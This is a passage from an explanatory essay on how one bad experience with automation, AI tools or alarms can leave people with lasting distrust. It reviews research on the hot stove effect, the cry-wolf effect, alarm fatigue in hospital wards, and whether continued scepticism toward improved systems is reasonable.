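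The result also depends on how much evidence the user starts with. If her initial 80% comes from eight successes and two failures, a failure on the first use lowers her estimate only to 73%, and about 4% of such users ever quit. An early failure is therefore more likely than a late one to make people quit, even if they give every failure the same weight. Riders in the driverless pod slowly regained trust after an incident on their first trip, but they took the other eight trips as part of the trial. If they had been free to leave, some might never have learned that the pod was usually fine.

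### Using a system less often

Many people use a tool less after a bad start rather than giving it up. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that using it less is enough to produce the bias. In the proof, a person tries an option a fixed number of times and averages the results. She then tries it again, more times if the average was high than if it was low, and averages all the results. Her final average tends to be too low, whatever their distribution.

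A hypothetical AI drafting tool saves no time on average compared with writing by hand, but it may save or waste several minutes on any one report. Two people each try it on two reports. Anyone who saved time overall then uses it for ten more reports, while anyone who lost time uses it for only one more.

The first person saves ten minutes per report at the start, 20 minutes in total. Her next ten reports should add nothing to this on average, so her average saving falls to 20/12, or 1.7 minutes per report. The second person loses ten minutes per report at the start. After one more report, her average is still a loss of 20/3, or 6.7 minutes per report. Both averages began ten minutes from the true average of zero, but the second person's is now four times as far from it as the first person's.

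Denrell gives a formula for the average error across all users when results follow a bell curve. If the dividing line between a good and a bad start is the option's true average, the formula is:

average error = −σ × √k × (h − l) / (√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h))

Suppose users try the tool k = 2 times, then use it h = 10 more times after a good start but only l = 1 more time after a bad one, and results vary with a standard deviation of σ = 10 minutes. Users then underestimate the tool by 1.4 minutes per report on average, and about 59% of them think it wastes time. If they quit after a bad start (l = 0), the average error is 2.4 minutes. If they use it five more times (l = 5), the error is only 0.3 minutes. Using the tool much less after a bad start therefore causes about 60% of the error that quitting does, but using it half as often causes little error.

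The error also shrinks with further use, because any average approaches the true value as results accumulate. But this may take a very long time for someone who uses the tool twice a year.

Denrell shows that most people can end up pessimistic about an option even if they are ideal Bayesian learners, who give small samples less weight and combine them correctly with what they knew beforehand. Averaged over many options, their beliefs are unbiased, but 53.4% of them in one simulation, and 57.7% in another with more variable results, end up believing that their option is worse than average. The pessimists outnumber the optimists but hold milder opinions because they have less evidence. An average trust rating could therefore be accurate even if most users rated the system too low.

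The bias reverses if people gather more evidence after a bad start than after a good one. This may be common with automation, because people who have seen an aid fail tend to check it more, as the students in the spacecraft experiment did. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) argues that this extra checking may also teach people more about judging for themselves. A user who keeps using the aid and checks it has better evidence about it than she had before the failure. Users who have seen no errors may stop checking and go on trusting an aid too much. Whether a failure leads to lasting distrust depends a good deal on whether the user responds by checking the aid or by giving it up.

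### Experiments with bees and strangers

Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, tested whether people learn less when avoiding something also keeps them from seeing the outcome. Their 101 participants played beekeepers who visited 64 hives and decided at each one whether to collect honey. The 16 kinds of bee differed in four features, such as spotted or striped bodies and single or double wings. Collecting honey from friendly bees earned the player two cents, and collecting it from dangerous bees lost ten. The four dangerous kinds were those with one particular combination of two features, such as spots and double wings.

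One group had to try collecting honey from a hive to learn whether its bees were dangerous. The other group also learned this about the hives they avoided. In a final test without feedback, the second group made the right choice 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the first.

The lower score came largely from a rule that was too simple. A beekeeper who avoids all spotted bees will never get stung and will be right about 12 of the 16 kinds, or 75%, but she will never discover that half of the spotted bees are harmless. In the test, people who had seen outcomes only when they collected honey made choices that matched a one-feature rule like this on 83% of trials. The other group's choices matched one on 74% of trials, which is about how often the correct rule would match by coincidence.

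People who saw fewer outcomes also thought more hives were dangerous (35.8%, compared with 28.2% among those who saw every outcome and a true figure of 25%), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They used a simpler rule but earned about as much on average in the test as the other group, partly because a few people in the other group collected honey from almost every hive and often got stung.

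Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a learning model. The model kept avoiding some friendly bees when it received outcomes only for the hives it approached, but it developed no bias when it received the same number of outcomes from randomly chosen hives. The bias therefore arose because avoidance removed the particular outcomes that would have corrected the rule, not because there were too few outcomes overall.

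Each kind of bee always gives the same result, so luck plays no part here. The same could happen with a perfectly consistent machine. Suppose an AI tool misreads tables in scanned documents but reads other tables and other scanned pages correctly. A user who sees it fail on a scanned table may decide that it can't read scans at all. She will keep using it for other documents, with good results, and never learn that it could have read most of her scans.

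The closest experiment on trust itself involves people rather than machines. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in a game played for money. Some participants learned what a stranger had done only if they had chosen to trust that person, others learned it every time, and a third group never learned it.

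In *The Trust Gap*, psychologist Jeremy Dean describes an experiment in which 120 participants watched 56 videos and could keep €7.50 or risk it on a stranger, who might then share a pot of €30 or keep it all. Participants thought that 52% of the strangers would share, but 80% did. Those who saw every outcome raised their estimate to 71% and trusted the stranger 70.1% of the time. Those who saw outcomes only after trusting someone, and those who saw none, remained more cynical.

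This is good evidence that full feedback corrects distrust better than feedback only about the people one has trusted. It is weaker evidence about how distrust begins, because the participants were already too cynical when they arrived, and the researchers did not give some of them a bad first experience to see whether its effect lasted.

The result may also not carry over to machines unchanged. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe two studies in which 64% and 56% of people trusted a stranger, although only 30% should have, given the odds they expected and the risks they were willing to take. They attribute this to a social norm, since refusing to trust someone implies that the person is dishonest. Few people worry about insulting a machine. If politeness makes people keep trusting strangers they doubt, and so keep learning about them, its absence could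 make it easier to give up on a machine for good.

### A doctor and a diagnostic machine

A professional who supervises a machine may keep seeing its recommendations after she stops trusting it, but she often doesn't find out whether they were right. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model this with a doctor who decides whether patients need a biopsy. She learns whether a patient was ill only if she does the biopsy, regardless of what the machine recommended. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

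Suppose 20 of every 100 patients have the disease. The doctor correctly diagnoses 85% of the ill patients and 85% of the healthy ones. The machine correctly diagnoses 90% of each group, but she doesn't know this and thinks its accuracy might be only 80%. When they disagree, she follows whichever of them she thinks is probably more accurate.

If she follows the machine, she sends 26 patients for a biopsy, 18 of them ill and eight healthy. She sees the eight false alarms, but not that the machine was right about 72 of the 74 patients it cleared. If she is judging whether the machine is 90% or 80% accurate, each false alarm halves the odds that it is the 90% machine, because the 80% machine would raise twice as many. Each correct detection raises those odds by only an eighth. The eight false alarms therefore outweigh the 18 correct detections, and her trust falls.

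Once she trusts the machine less than herself, she does the biopsies her own judgement recommends, about 29 per 100 patients. She now sees how the machine would have classified all of these patients, including some it would have cleared. It would have classified 26 of them correctly, so her trust rises. When it has risen enough, she follows the machine again, and its false alarms start to lower her trust. With these numbers, she will keep switching between the machine's advice and her own judgement indefinitely. The same happens whenever fewer than about 40% of patients have the disease.

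So distrust gives this doctor a fairer sample of the machine's work than trust does, whereas in the basic hot stove effect it cuts off the evidence. She would lose that sample only if she switched the machine off or stopped looking at its recommendations.

The doctor can still reject the better machine permanently if she gives its errors too much weight. In this example, if she weighs each error a little more than one and a half times as heavily as the evidence justifies, her trust falls even when she sees the fairer sample. Even if she weighs errors correctly, she may settle permanently on following a worse machine when most patients have the disease, because she never does the biopsies that would reveal the cases it misses.

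The wavering depends on the doctor's mistake of ignoring patients who had no biopsy, even though the machine's recommendations for them are evidence of its accuracy. A machine that was right only 80% of the time would have recommended 32 biopsies, half of them unnecessary, instead of 26. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who took account of the recommendations for unverified patients would eventually learn which machine she had. She would also learn this if she found out what happened to every patient.

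The model is therefore a reason to be careful about calling people averse to algorithms. As ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* points out, someone may keep overruling a better machine because she cannot learn from her work that it is better. But this is a mathematical result that de Véricourt and Gurkan did not test on doctors.

### When people find their way back

A bad impression need not last if users can see how the system performs even when they don't rely on it, as people could in the experiments with flood forecasts, share prices and crowdfunding projects. In the worked example, a user who quit after one failure would return as soon as she saw the aid get one answer right. An employer could make this possible by letting a system run in the background and showing staff its answers next to the actual results.

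Required use has the same effect, as the comparison with the employer's rule shows. Sharing a system with others can also have this effect. If a nurse distrusts a monitor but her colleagues leave it on, she will keep seeing whether it is right.

Trying the system again occasionally also works if the user does it enough times. After one failure on the first use, a successful retry brings her estimate back to 71%. But the retry has a 10% chance of failing, which would lower her estimate to 4/7, or 57%, and she would then need three successes in a row to return to 70%. People who retry a tool once a year and give up at the first error could therefore take several years to return to using it.

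Users may do better to decide in advance how long to try a system. If every user in the example committed to ten uses before judging the aid, only 1.3% would quit afterward, compared with about 14% when they are free to quit at any time. But they would also have to use bad aids ten times. With an aid that is right half the time, a user would make about five errors in those ten uses, two more than she would have made alone.

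In Denrell and March's general account of this trade-off, people who learn slowly, learn imprecisely or remember less reliably try risky and new options more, because they are slower to avoid an option after a bad result. But they also stay longer with options that really are bad. Similarly, a driver who only vaguely remembers why she stopped using lane assistance may be more likely to try it again than one who remembers the incident clearly.

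Reports from other users can replace personal experience. In the worked example, somebody who quit could ask ten colleagues and expect good reports from eight or nine. But reports can be biased for the same reason as individual opinions. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a "collective hot stove effect" in shared ratings. If people avoid products with poor reviews, and only buyers write reviews, a low rating discourages the purchases that could raise it. A tool whose first few reviewers were unlucky may have a bad reputation among people who have never tried it. Reports from current users can also be biased, in the tool's favor, because the people who had the worst experiences have left.

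### Few direct tests with machines

The logic of the hot stove effect is well established, but there is less evidence about how often it occurs. Denrell considers the experimental evidence for the effect in individual learners good. Nine years earlier, Rich and Gureckis found that the simplest version, in which bad luck with a single option leads to lasting avoidance, was surprisingly difficult to produce in the laboratory.

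One reason may be that participants know they are there to learn. In the bee experiment, people who saw outcomes only when they collected honey tried more hives in the first quarter of the task than people who saw every outcome. The first group seem to have accepted some stings to get information. They also knew how many hives were left, so they could judge how long the information would be useful. Someone with a report due in an hour is less likely to use a tool she distrusts just to find out whether it has improved.

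Direct tests are even scarcer for automation and AI. A proper test would let people stop using a system after a failure, hide its later performance from them, and compare them with people who could see it. Experiments on AI advice usually don't do this. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), for example, studies how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, but it gives participants no explicit feedback and leaves learning from feedback to future work. In the study by Rittenberg and colleagues, the group whose trust fell while their aid improved may have stopped considering its recommendations, but the researchers did not vary whether people could see the outcomes.

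Researchers could fairly easily test whether avoiding an aid preserves distrust of it. Three groups would use an aid that is right 90% of the time but fails on the first trial, and they would be free to work alone from then on. The first group would see the aid's answer and the correct one after every trial, and the second only after trials on which they used the aid. The third would see both answers as often as the second, but on randomly chosen trials. If the second group returned to the aid less than the third, that would show that avoidance itself, and not just a lack of information, was preserving the distrust. A fourth group, whose aid succeeded on the first trial and failed on the twentieth, would show how much a good record reduces the chance that people stop using the aid after a failure.

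The studies discussed here also don't show how many people abandon a tool at work or at home after a single failure. Denrell cites field evidence from Dittmar and Duchin, but it concerns executives whose past professional experiences affected how much financial risk their companies took. Records of software use could fill part of this gap if they showed what went wrong before each person left. People also drop tools because they change jobs, finish a project or find something better, so a fall in the number of users doesn't show how many left out of distrust. A company could learn more by choosing some lapsed users at random and showing them the tool's recent results on work like theirs. If many of them came back and kept using it, they had probably stayed away because they hadn't seen such results.

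## How long the cry-wolf effect and alarm fatigue last

The hot stove effect can apply to alarms even though a nurse can't stop hearing the monitors on her ward the way someone can stop opening an AI tool they distrust. She usually has to go and look to find out whether a patient is in danger, and people look less often after many false alarms.

### Distrust and overload

Frequent alarms can weaken people's responses in two ways. In the cry-wolf effect, people learn that most alarms are false, so they doubt the next one. In alarm fatigue, the number of alarms wears people down until they stop noticing them or can't keep up, whether or not they believe them.

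A warning siren in Carnation, Washington, repeatedly went off when there was no danger. One resident told the magazine Nautilus that another alarm would still give her a rush of panic, but that she would wait and try to find out whether it was real. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said. This is the cry-wolf effect without alarm fatigue, because the siren still frightens her. A nurse who no longer notices a monitor that beeps every few minutes has alarm fatigue, but she might still believe the monitor if she noticed it.

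Recovery should depend on whether people distrust the alarms or are fatigued by them. Distrust should ease when a larger share of alarms are true and people can see that they are. Fatigue should ease when there are fewer alarms, even if the share of true ones stays the same. For example, if a hospital merged repeated alarms about the same event, whether true or false, its nurses would hear fewer alarms but have no more reason to believe the next one.

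Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 studies and found that alarms leave nurses exhausted, anxious and overloaded, and also reduce their trust in the equipment. A few days off might relieve a nurse's exhaustion without restoring trust in the monitors.

Hospital researchers often measure the cry-wolf effect and alarm fatigue together. For example, *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) counts reduced trust in alarms as one part of alarm fatigue. If a combined score improves, it is hard to tell whether staff trust the alarms more or are less tired of them.

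### Why good detectors give mostly false alarms

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose the danger is present 1% of the time, and the monitor detects 95% of dangers but gives a false alarm in 5% of safe checks. Only 16% of its alarms are true. Suppose an upgrade then cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.5%.

| In 10,000 checks | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
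|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 495 | About 50 |
| All alarms | 590 | About 145 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 16% | 66% |

Designers often accept many false alarms because a missed danger can be much worse. They set the threshold so low that the slightest deviation from normal triggers an alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach.

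The upgrade should help with both distrust and fatigue, since it makes a larger share of alarms true and cuts their number by three-quarters. Nurses will probably notice that there are fewer alarms within a shift or two, but they may take much longer to notice that the remaining alarms are more often true.

If a nurse investigates ten alarms, the chance that at least five are true is about 1% with the old monitor and 91% with the new one, so ten would usually be enough for her to notice the improvement. But the new monitor takes about 690 checks to produce ten alarms, compared with 170 for the old one. If she investigates only 16% of alarms, to match the share that were true with the old monitor, the new one must produce about 62 alarms, over 4,300 checks, before she has investigated ten. If she investigates none, she may learn about the improvement only when an alarm she ignored turns out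 to have been true.

A nurse who judges the monitor by every alarm she has ever investigated, giving each equal weight, will need much longer. Suppose she has investigated 590 alarms from the old monitor, and 95 were true. She would have to investigate about 1,270 more from the new one before half of all the alarms she had seen were true. That would take about 88,000 checks, nearly nine times as many as it took to form her bad opinion. It would take this long partly because the new monitor sounds fewer alarms, which gives her fewer chances to see that they are more often true.

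### Alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by threatening people with electric shocks. In one version of his experiments, three warnings led up to the shock over several minutes, and participants could protect themselves at any time before it was due. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz treated the effect of false alarms on people's fear as separate from their effect on people's efforts to protect themselves. His book *Cry Wolf* (1984) also has a chapter on attempts to restore credibility by explaining why the false alarms occurred. Explaining is a form of repair, so those attempts can't show whether credibility returns on its own.

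Later researchers measured how closely people's responses follow the share of true alarms. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students other tasks to do while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, a strategy known as probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or none. More urgent alarms and easier tasks made a modest difference. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) published the results in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

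Probability matching leads to more wrong decisions than ignoring every alarm when most alarms are false. If 25% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random quarter of them, she makes the right decision 62.5% of the time. If she ignored them all, she would be right 75% of the time but miss every real danger. Matching also has an advantage if the alarms later improve, because someone who still responds to a quarter of them will find out.

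*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. The first has the same design as the 56-person trust study described earlier and probably uses the same data. In it, students decided whether to rework containers but could not check whether the alarms were true. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group.

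In every group, the detector caught 80% of faults and gave a false alarm for 40% of sound containers. Manzey and colleagues changed the share of true alarms only by changing how common faults were, from about 5% of containers in the lowest group to about 82% in the highest. People could therefore come to ignore an alarm system in a plant where faults are rare, even if they would obey the same system where faults are common.

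By the second half of the experiment, students in the group whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. The differences between the groups grew from the first half to the second, so practice with unreliable alarms strengthened the cry-wolf effect.

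These students knew how often the alarms were right, because they had practised on 100 containers with feedback and the researchers had then told them the exact rate. Ignoring every alarm gave the best results whenever fewer than half were true, so students who ignored them all had reason to start responding again only if most alarms became true.

If people respond only when enough alarms are true, a modest increase in the share of true alarms may have no effect. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were. Raising the share from 10% to 25% might leave people as slow as before, while raising it from 25% to 40% could make them much faster.

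The threshold should also depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If ignoring a true alarm is nine times as bad as responding to a false one, it makes sense to respond whenever more than 10% of alarms are true. Nurses might therefore respond to alarms that the students would have ignored.

In the other three experiments, participants could check whether an alarm was true, but checking took time away from their other work. The option to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort. Workload did change the results. Being able to check also matters for recovery, because people who check alarms can see when the alarms improve.

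Checking alarms also has drawbacks. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), students kept a cursor on a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. One group had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. These students could read the gauge themselves, and they agreed with 93% of the true alarms but only 35% of the false ones. Students whose aid made no errors agreed with 96% of its alarms.

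The false alarms therefore did little harm to students' responses when a failure was real. But those students tracked the target worse even while the aid was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. False alarms had weakened their reliance as well as their compliance. If the false alarms stopped, the students would fully recover only when they also stopped the extra checking. A study that measured only their responses to true alarms would miss this recovery, because the false alarms had barely affected those responses.

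### Hospital wards after a change

Hospitals have tried to reduce the harm from alarms by changing the alarms, training staff or both. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) mainly changed the alarms in a 20-bed heart and transplant intensive care unit in the United States, as described in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve*. They adjusted the heart monitors' default settings, delayed some alarms and switched off others, including several for extra heartbeats. Nurses also received brief training.

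Alarms fell from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day, or from about one every 16 minutes to one every 24. Of the unit's 39 nurses, 24 completed a survey both before and after the change. Their attitudes hardly changed. No more than six nurses changed their answer to any question, fewer than the eight that the researchers had decided would count as meaningful. Nearly all still agreed that nuisance alarms were frequent and reduced trust.

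This is weak evidence that distrust lasts. The nurses who said nuisance alarms were still frequent may have been right, since blood pressure alarms alone still sounded about 34 times per patient per day. Sowan and colleagues did not measure what share of the alarms were true, or whether nurses responded to them faster. They also sent the second survey only a few weeks after changing the settings. The nurses may have needed more time or a larger improvement.

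In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021) report an intervention in an Iranian intensive care unit that mainly aimed to change how staff handled alarms. Sixty nurses attended workshops on subjects such as replacing electrodes and adjusting alarm limits to each patient. In a second round of observation, which began two weeks later, effective responses had risen from 38.9% to 46.9% of alarms.

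But over 100 hours of observation, false alarms also fell from 552 to 255, while true ones, counting a few technical faults, rose from 142 to 267. This raised the share of true alarms from 20% to 51%, which could explain the better responses even if trust hadn't recovered. If staff had responded effectively to a constant 60% of true alarms and 34% of false ones, effective responses would still have risen from about 39% to 47% of all alarms.

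The number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245 because there were fewer alarms. The change in who responded was clearer. Nurses dealt with 43.1% of alarms before the workshops and 62.1% afterwards, while nursing assistants dealt with fewer. The training may have made nurses feel more responsible for the alarms. It is less likely to explain why true alarms nearly doubled, which may have happened because the patients in the second round were sicker.

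Ron and colleagues gave nurses, instead of doctors, the authority to set the limits that trigger a monitor's alarm in a children's and an adult intensive care unit at an Israeli hospital. The nurses first received training. Observers recorded alarms in 2022 and again in March 2024, about two months after the change.

Response times did not improve. The average rose from 1.82 to 2.33 seconds in the children's unit and from 3.17 to 4.68 seconds in the adult unit, excluding responses that took more than 20 seconds. The increase in the children's unit could easily have been due to chance, and the evidence for an increase in the adult unit was mixed. Staff also went to the bedside less often and more often just looked up at the monitor. Ron and colleagues suggest that staff were responding more deliberately, but fatigue could also explain this pattern.

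The share of monitor alarms that staff responded to rose slightly in the children's unit, from 65% to 69%. In the adult unit, the share stayed at 50% according to the study's summary, but fell significantly, from 64% to 45%, according to its detailed results.

| Unit | Main change | Alarms | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sowan and colleagues | New default settings | 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day | Attitudes almost unchanged |
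| Yousefinya and colleagues | Staff training | 20% to 51% true | Effective responses up from 38.9% to 46.9% |
| Ron and colleagues, children | Nurses set the limits | 13 to 20 per half-hour session | Responses up from 65% to 69% |
| Ron and colleagues, adults | Nurses set the limits | 23 to 11 per half-hour session | Responses down from 64% to 45% |

The two Israeli units showed the opposite of what one would expect from fatigue. In the adult unit, alarms of all kinds fell by more than half per session, yet staff responded to a smaller share of the alarms from monitors. In the children's unit, alarms became more frequent and the response rate rose slightly. But the counts come from only 8 to 13 half-hour sessions per unit in each period, and the patients were different, so the data are too limited to show that fewer alarms make staff less responsive.

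It is also unclear how much the nurses' behaviour had changed. After the training, half of the nurses in the children's unit regularly set alarm limits themselves, compared with 17% in the adult unit. The share of survey respondents who said they became indifferent to repeated alarms rose from 14% to 43% in the adult unit and fell from 25% to zero in the children's unit. These results suggest that the change worked better where nurses used their new authority, but only 10 to 21 people in each unit answered each survey.

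Bråberg and colleagues also mention a study by Bi and colleagues in which alarm fatigue fell after nurses learned to manage alarms and adjust them to individual patients, which also reduced false alarms. As in the Iranian unit, the alarms themselves changed, so the improvement doesn't show that training alone restores people's responses.

### Warnings that people keep following

False alarms don't always produce a cry-wolf effect. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly.

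Controllers often redirected aircraft before the alert sounded, because they could already see the problem developing. They were in much the same position as Manzey's participants who could check the alarms. Controllers complied less with the alerts when a conflict was harder to visualise, which also suggests that seeing the traffic helped them decide which alerts to believe. More than half of the alerts were also true, whereas most alarms in many hospitals are false.

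The evidence on tornado warnings is divided. According to *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where more of the warnings are false, other things being equal. Expected deaths are 12% to 29% higher in areas where the share of false warnings is one standard deviation higher. Deaths are a more reliable measure than what people say they would do in a storm, but they don't directly show who ignored a warning.

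Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found, by contrast, that neither the actual share of false warnings in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents' estimates of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the real figure, and people who gave higher estimates were more likely to act. If people don't know how accurate their local warnings are, making the warnings more accurate may not change their behaviour.

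Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf* points out that calling the cry-wolf effect a myth, as some researchers do, can be misleading. One researcher who called it a myth meant only that false alarms don't always weaken later warnings, which implies that they sometimes do.

In the driving experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds whether their reliability was high or low. In some earlier driving studies, people responded better to more reliable warnings, but in others the rate of false alarms made little difference. People may ignore even reliable warnings because the sounds come at a bad time or add nothing to what they can see, and reducing false alarms would not fix either problem.

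### Persistence after alarms improve

There is good evidence that people respond less while most alarms are false, at least when they can't check whether an alarm is true. Little is known about how long this lasts after the alarms improve. Manzey and colleagues compared people who worked with different shares of true alarms, but nobody switched from a bad system to a good one. The hospital researchers observed staff after a change, but they didn't follow the same people's responses to true and false alarms until the responses levelled off.

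The tornado study estimates that a fall in the national share of false warnings reduced deaths by 4% to 11% over the period studied, which ended in 2004. This suggests that improvement may help, but the estimate probably comes from applying the general link between false warnings and deaths to the national figures, not from watching people regain trust. The study also found similar effects whether it counted false warnings over shorter or longer periods. This could mean that old false alarms still matter, or only that areas with many false warnings in one year tend to have many in the next.

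Studies of other kinds of automation suggest that recovery times might vary widely. In the experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, people who never learned whether an aid had been right trusted it less and less, even as it became perfect. By contrast, the students in Manzey's study knew exactly how often their alarms were true, and most of those with reliable alarms responded to nearly all of them. Recovery on a ward could therefore take anything from a few alarms to years, depending on how often nurses find out whether an alarm was true.

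A ward's response rate can also recover through staff turnover, without any nurse changing their mind. Suppose ten nurses who ignore most alarms work on a ward where the alarms have improved, and two of them leave each year. If their replacements respond to every alarm, the ward's response rate will rise steadily for five years, even if the original nurses never respond more often. Ron and colleagues could not rule out an effect of turnover, because their surveys were anonymous and about 18 months apart. Sowan and colleagues avoided this problem by matching each nurse's two surveys.

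## Whether lasting distrust is reasonable caution or costly disuse

A nurse who still ignores a monitor's alarms a year after an upgrade may be missing warnings that would help her patients. But if nobody has shown her that more of the alarms are now true, she has little reason to trust them.

Writers on trust disagree about how to judge lasting distrust. Walker and colleagues give distrust of an automated car that drives safely and legally as an example of poor calibration, and researchers who study algorithm aversion count avoiding a better algorithm as a loss. But Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that distrust can be the right attitude to an AI system, and perhaps even a virtue. Peters and Visser (2023) argue in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that some distrust helps people avoid both overtrust and disuse.

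Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge people's trust by how well it matches the automation's actual reliability (calibration) or by whether they have good reason for it (warranted trust). A driver can be badly calibrated through no fault of her own, so her distrust can be reasonable and still keep her from using automation that would help her.

### The case for caution

A failure is evidence, and it often corrects trust that was too high. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. They tended to rely on the assistant heavily from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

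A failure may be evidence about only one task. Paaßen and colleagues note that people can both trust and distrust the same system, and they consider it appropriate to trust a system with the tasks it was built for while distrusting it with others. A single failure justifies distrusting a system with similar tasks much better than it justifies distrusting the system in general.

Cautious users also rarely know whether anyone has fixed the cause of the failure. They may not be able to tell from later results, especially if they can't check the answers, which makes a repair no easier to detect than a fault. When Jones and colleagues showed people the correct answer after each conversation, people followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without the correct answers, they followed the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the wrong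 one 48%.

In many cases, though, a user could check whether the automation still fails. If an AI tool misread a scanned table last month, she can give it the same table again, and a few similar ones. If the test takes two minutes and she never tries it, she is partly choosing to stay uncertain.

Missing a failure may do far more harm than losing some convenience. Lee and See mention pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. A pilot who watches the autopilot too closely gives up only some time and attention. However, distrust isn't always safe, because people make mistakes when they work by hand. It may also harm others, as when a doctor ignores a correct automated diagnosis.

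Some distrust doesn't depend on how often a system fails. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system to predict customers' illnesses and raises their premiums based on the predictions. A customer might reasonably distrust the system even if independent agencies had certified it, because the insurer profits from overestimating her risk. A long run of accurate predictions would not remove that conflict of interest. But the conflict is a reason to distrust the insurer's use of the system from the start, not a reason to keep distrusting a tool after one mistake.

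### Analysts who stay sceptical

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, defend people who remain sceptical after a tool improves. Their participants sorted security alerts with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some increasingly accepted its recommendations and made decisions faster. Others, who had received misleading recommendations early on, kept checking its work by hand and often overrode it, even when it handled later alerts correctly.

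Malamas and Koutras argue that researchers shouldn't treat such disagreement with the system as user error. In their view, both heavy reliance and lasting scepticism can be rational ways to manage uncertainty, workload and risk.

The study only weakly supports this view. Malamas and Koutras report no sample size or statistical tests, and not all of the participants were professional analysts. They say everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so the early errors can't by themselves explain why some people became reliant and others sceptical. Two people can reasonably respond to the same evidence in opposite ways if they started with different expectations or face different consequences, but the study measured neither. Even sceptical participants were more likely to accept recommendations worded assertively, which suggests that they weren't responding only to evidence about the tool's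 accuracy.

### The case against staying away

People may reject a system that does the job better than they do. In the experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, people's initial answers were right 61% of the time and the AI's recommendations 76%, yet people did not change their beliefs in 78.6% of cases. If they had always adopted the AI's answer, they would have been right about 15 more times in every 100.

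Some of this lack of change was to be expected, because the AI often agreed with what participants already thought. Under one model in the paper, people would make no change in about half of cases even if their beliefs and the recommendations were completely random. The participants' reluctance made them less accurate, but it may have been reasonable, because without explicit feedback they had no direct way to learn that the AI was better.

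A system that performs better on average is also not necessarily better in every case. A doctor who is less accurate than a diagnostic tool overall may still be right to overrule it on a disease she knows well.

Critics of lasting distrust add that one error is weak evidence that an aid is unreliable. A person who gets 39 of 100 answers wrong and stops using an aid after one mistake is holding it to a standard she can't meet herself. One error is much stronger evidence when a system should almost never fail. If a manufacturer's claim of one failure in a million uses were true, the chance of a failure within the first 100 uses would be only about one in 10,000.

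The last objection is that people who avoid a system won't see it improve, as in the hot stove effect. This is a good reason to keep checking the system's results, but people can do that without relying on it. People who do use a system may also fail to notice changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes earlier research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

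Paaßen and colleagues accept that distrust may delay useful systems, and they ask how long an institution should wait for everyone to overcome it. They argue that the delay is worthwhile for many current uses of AI, because AI has often been involved in discrimination, surveillance and data theft, and people need time to decide which uses they will accept. This argument supports waiting before adopting a system more strongly than it supports distrusting one long after a failure, because they do not say when the waiting should end.

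### How far one failure should lower trust

A user can estimate warranted trust by applying the evidence-counting model described earlier to failure rates.

Suppose a user expects a tool to fail 1% of the time, and weighs this expectation as if she had already seen one failure in 100 uses. If the tool then fails once, her estimate rises to 2/101, or 1.98%. It takes 99 more uses without a failure to bring it back to 2/200, or 1%. Another user expects a 10% failure rate, as if she had seen one failure in ten uses. One failure raises her estimate to 2/11, or 18.2%, but nine uses without a failure bring it back to 10%.

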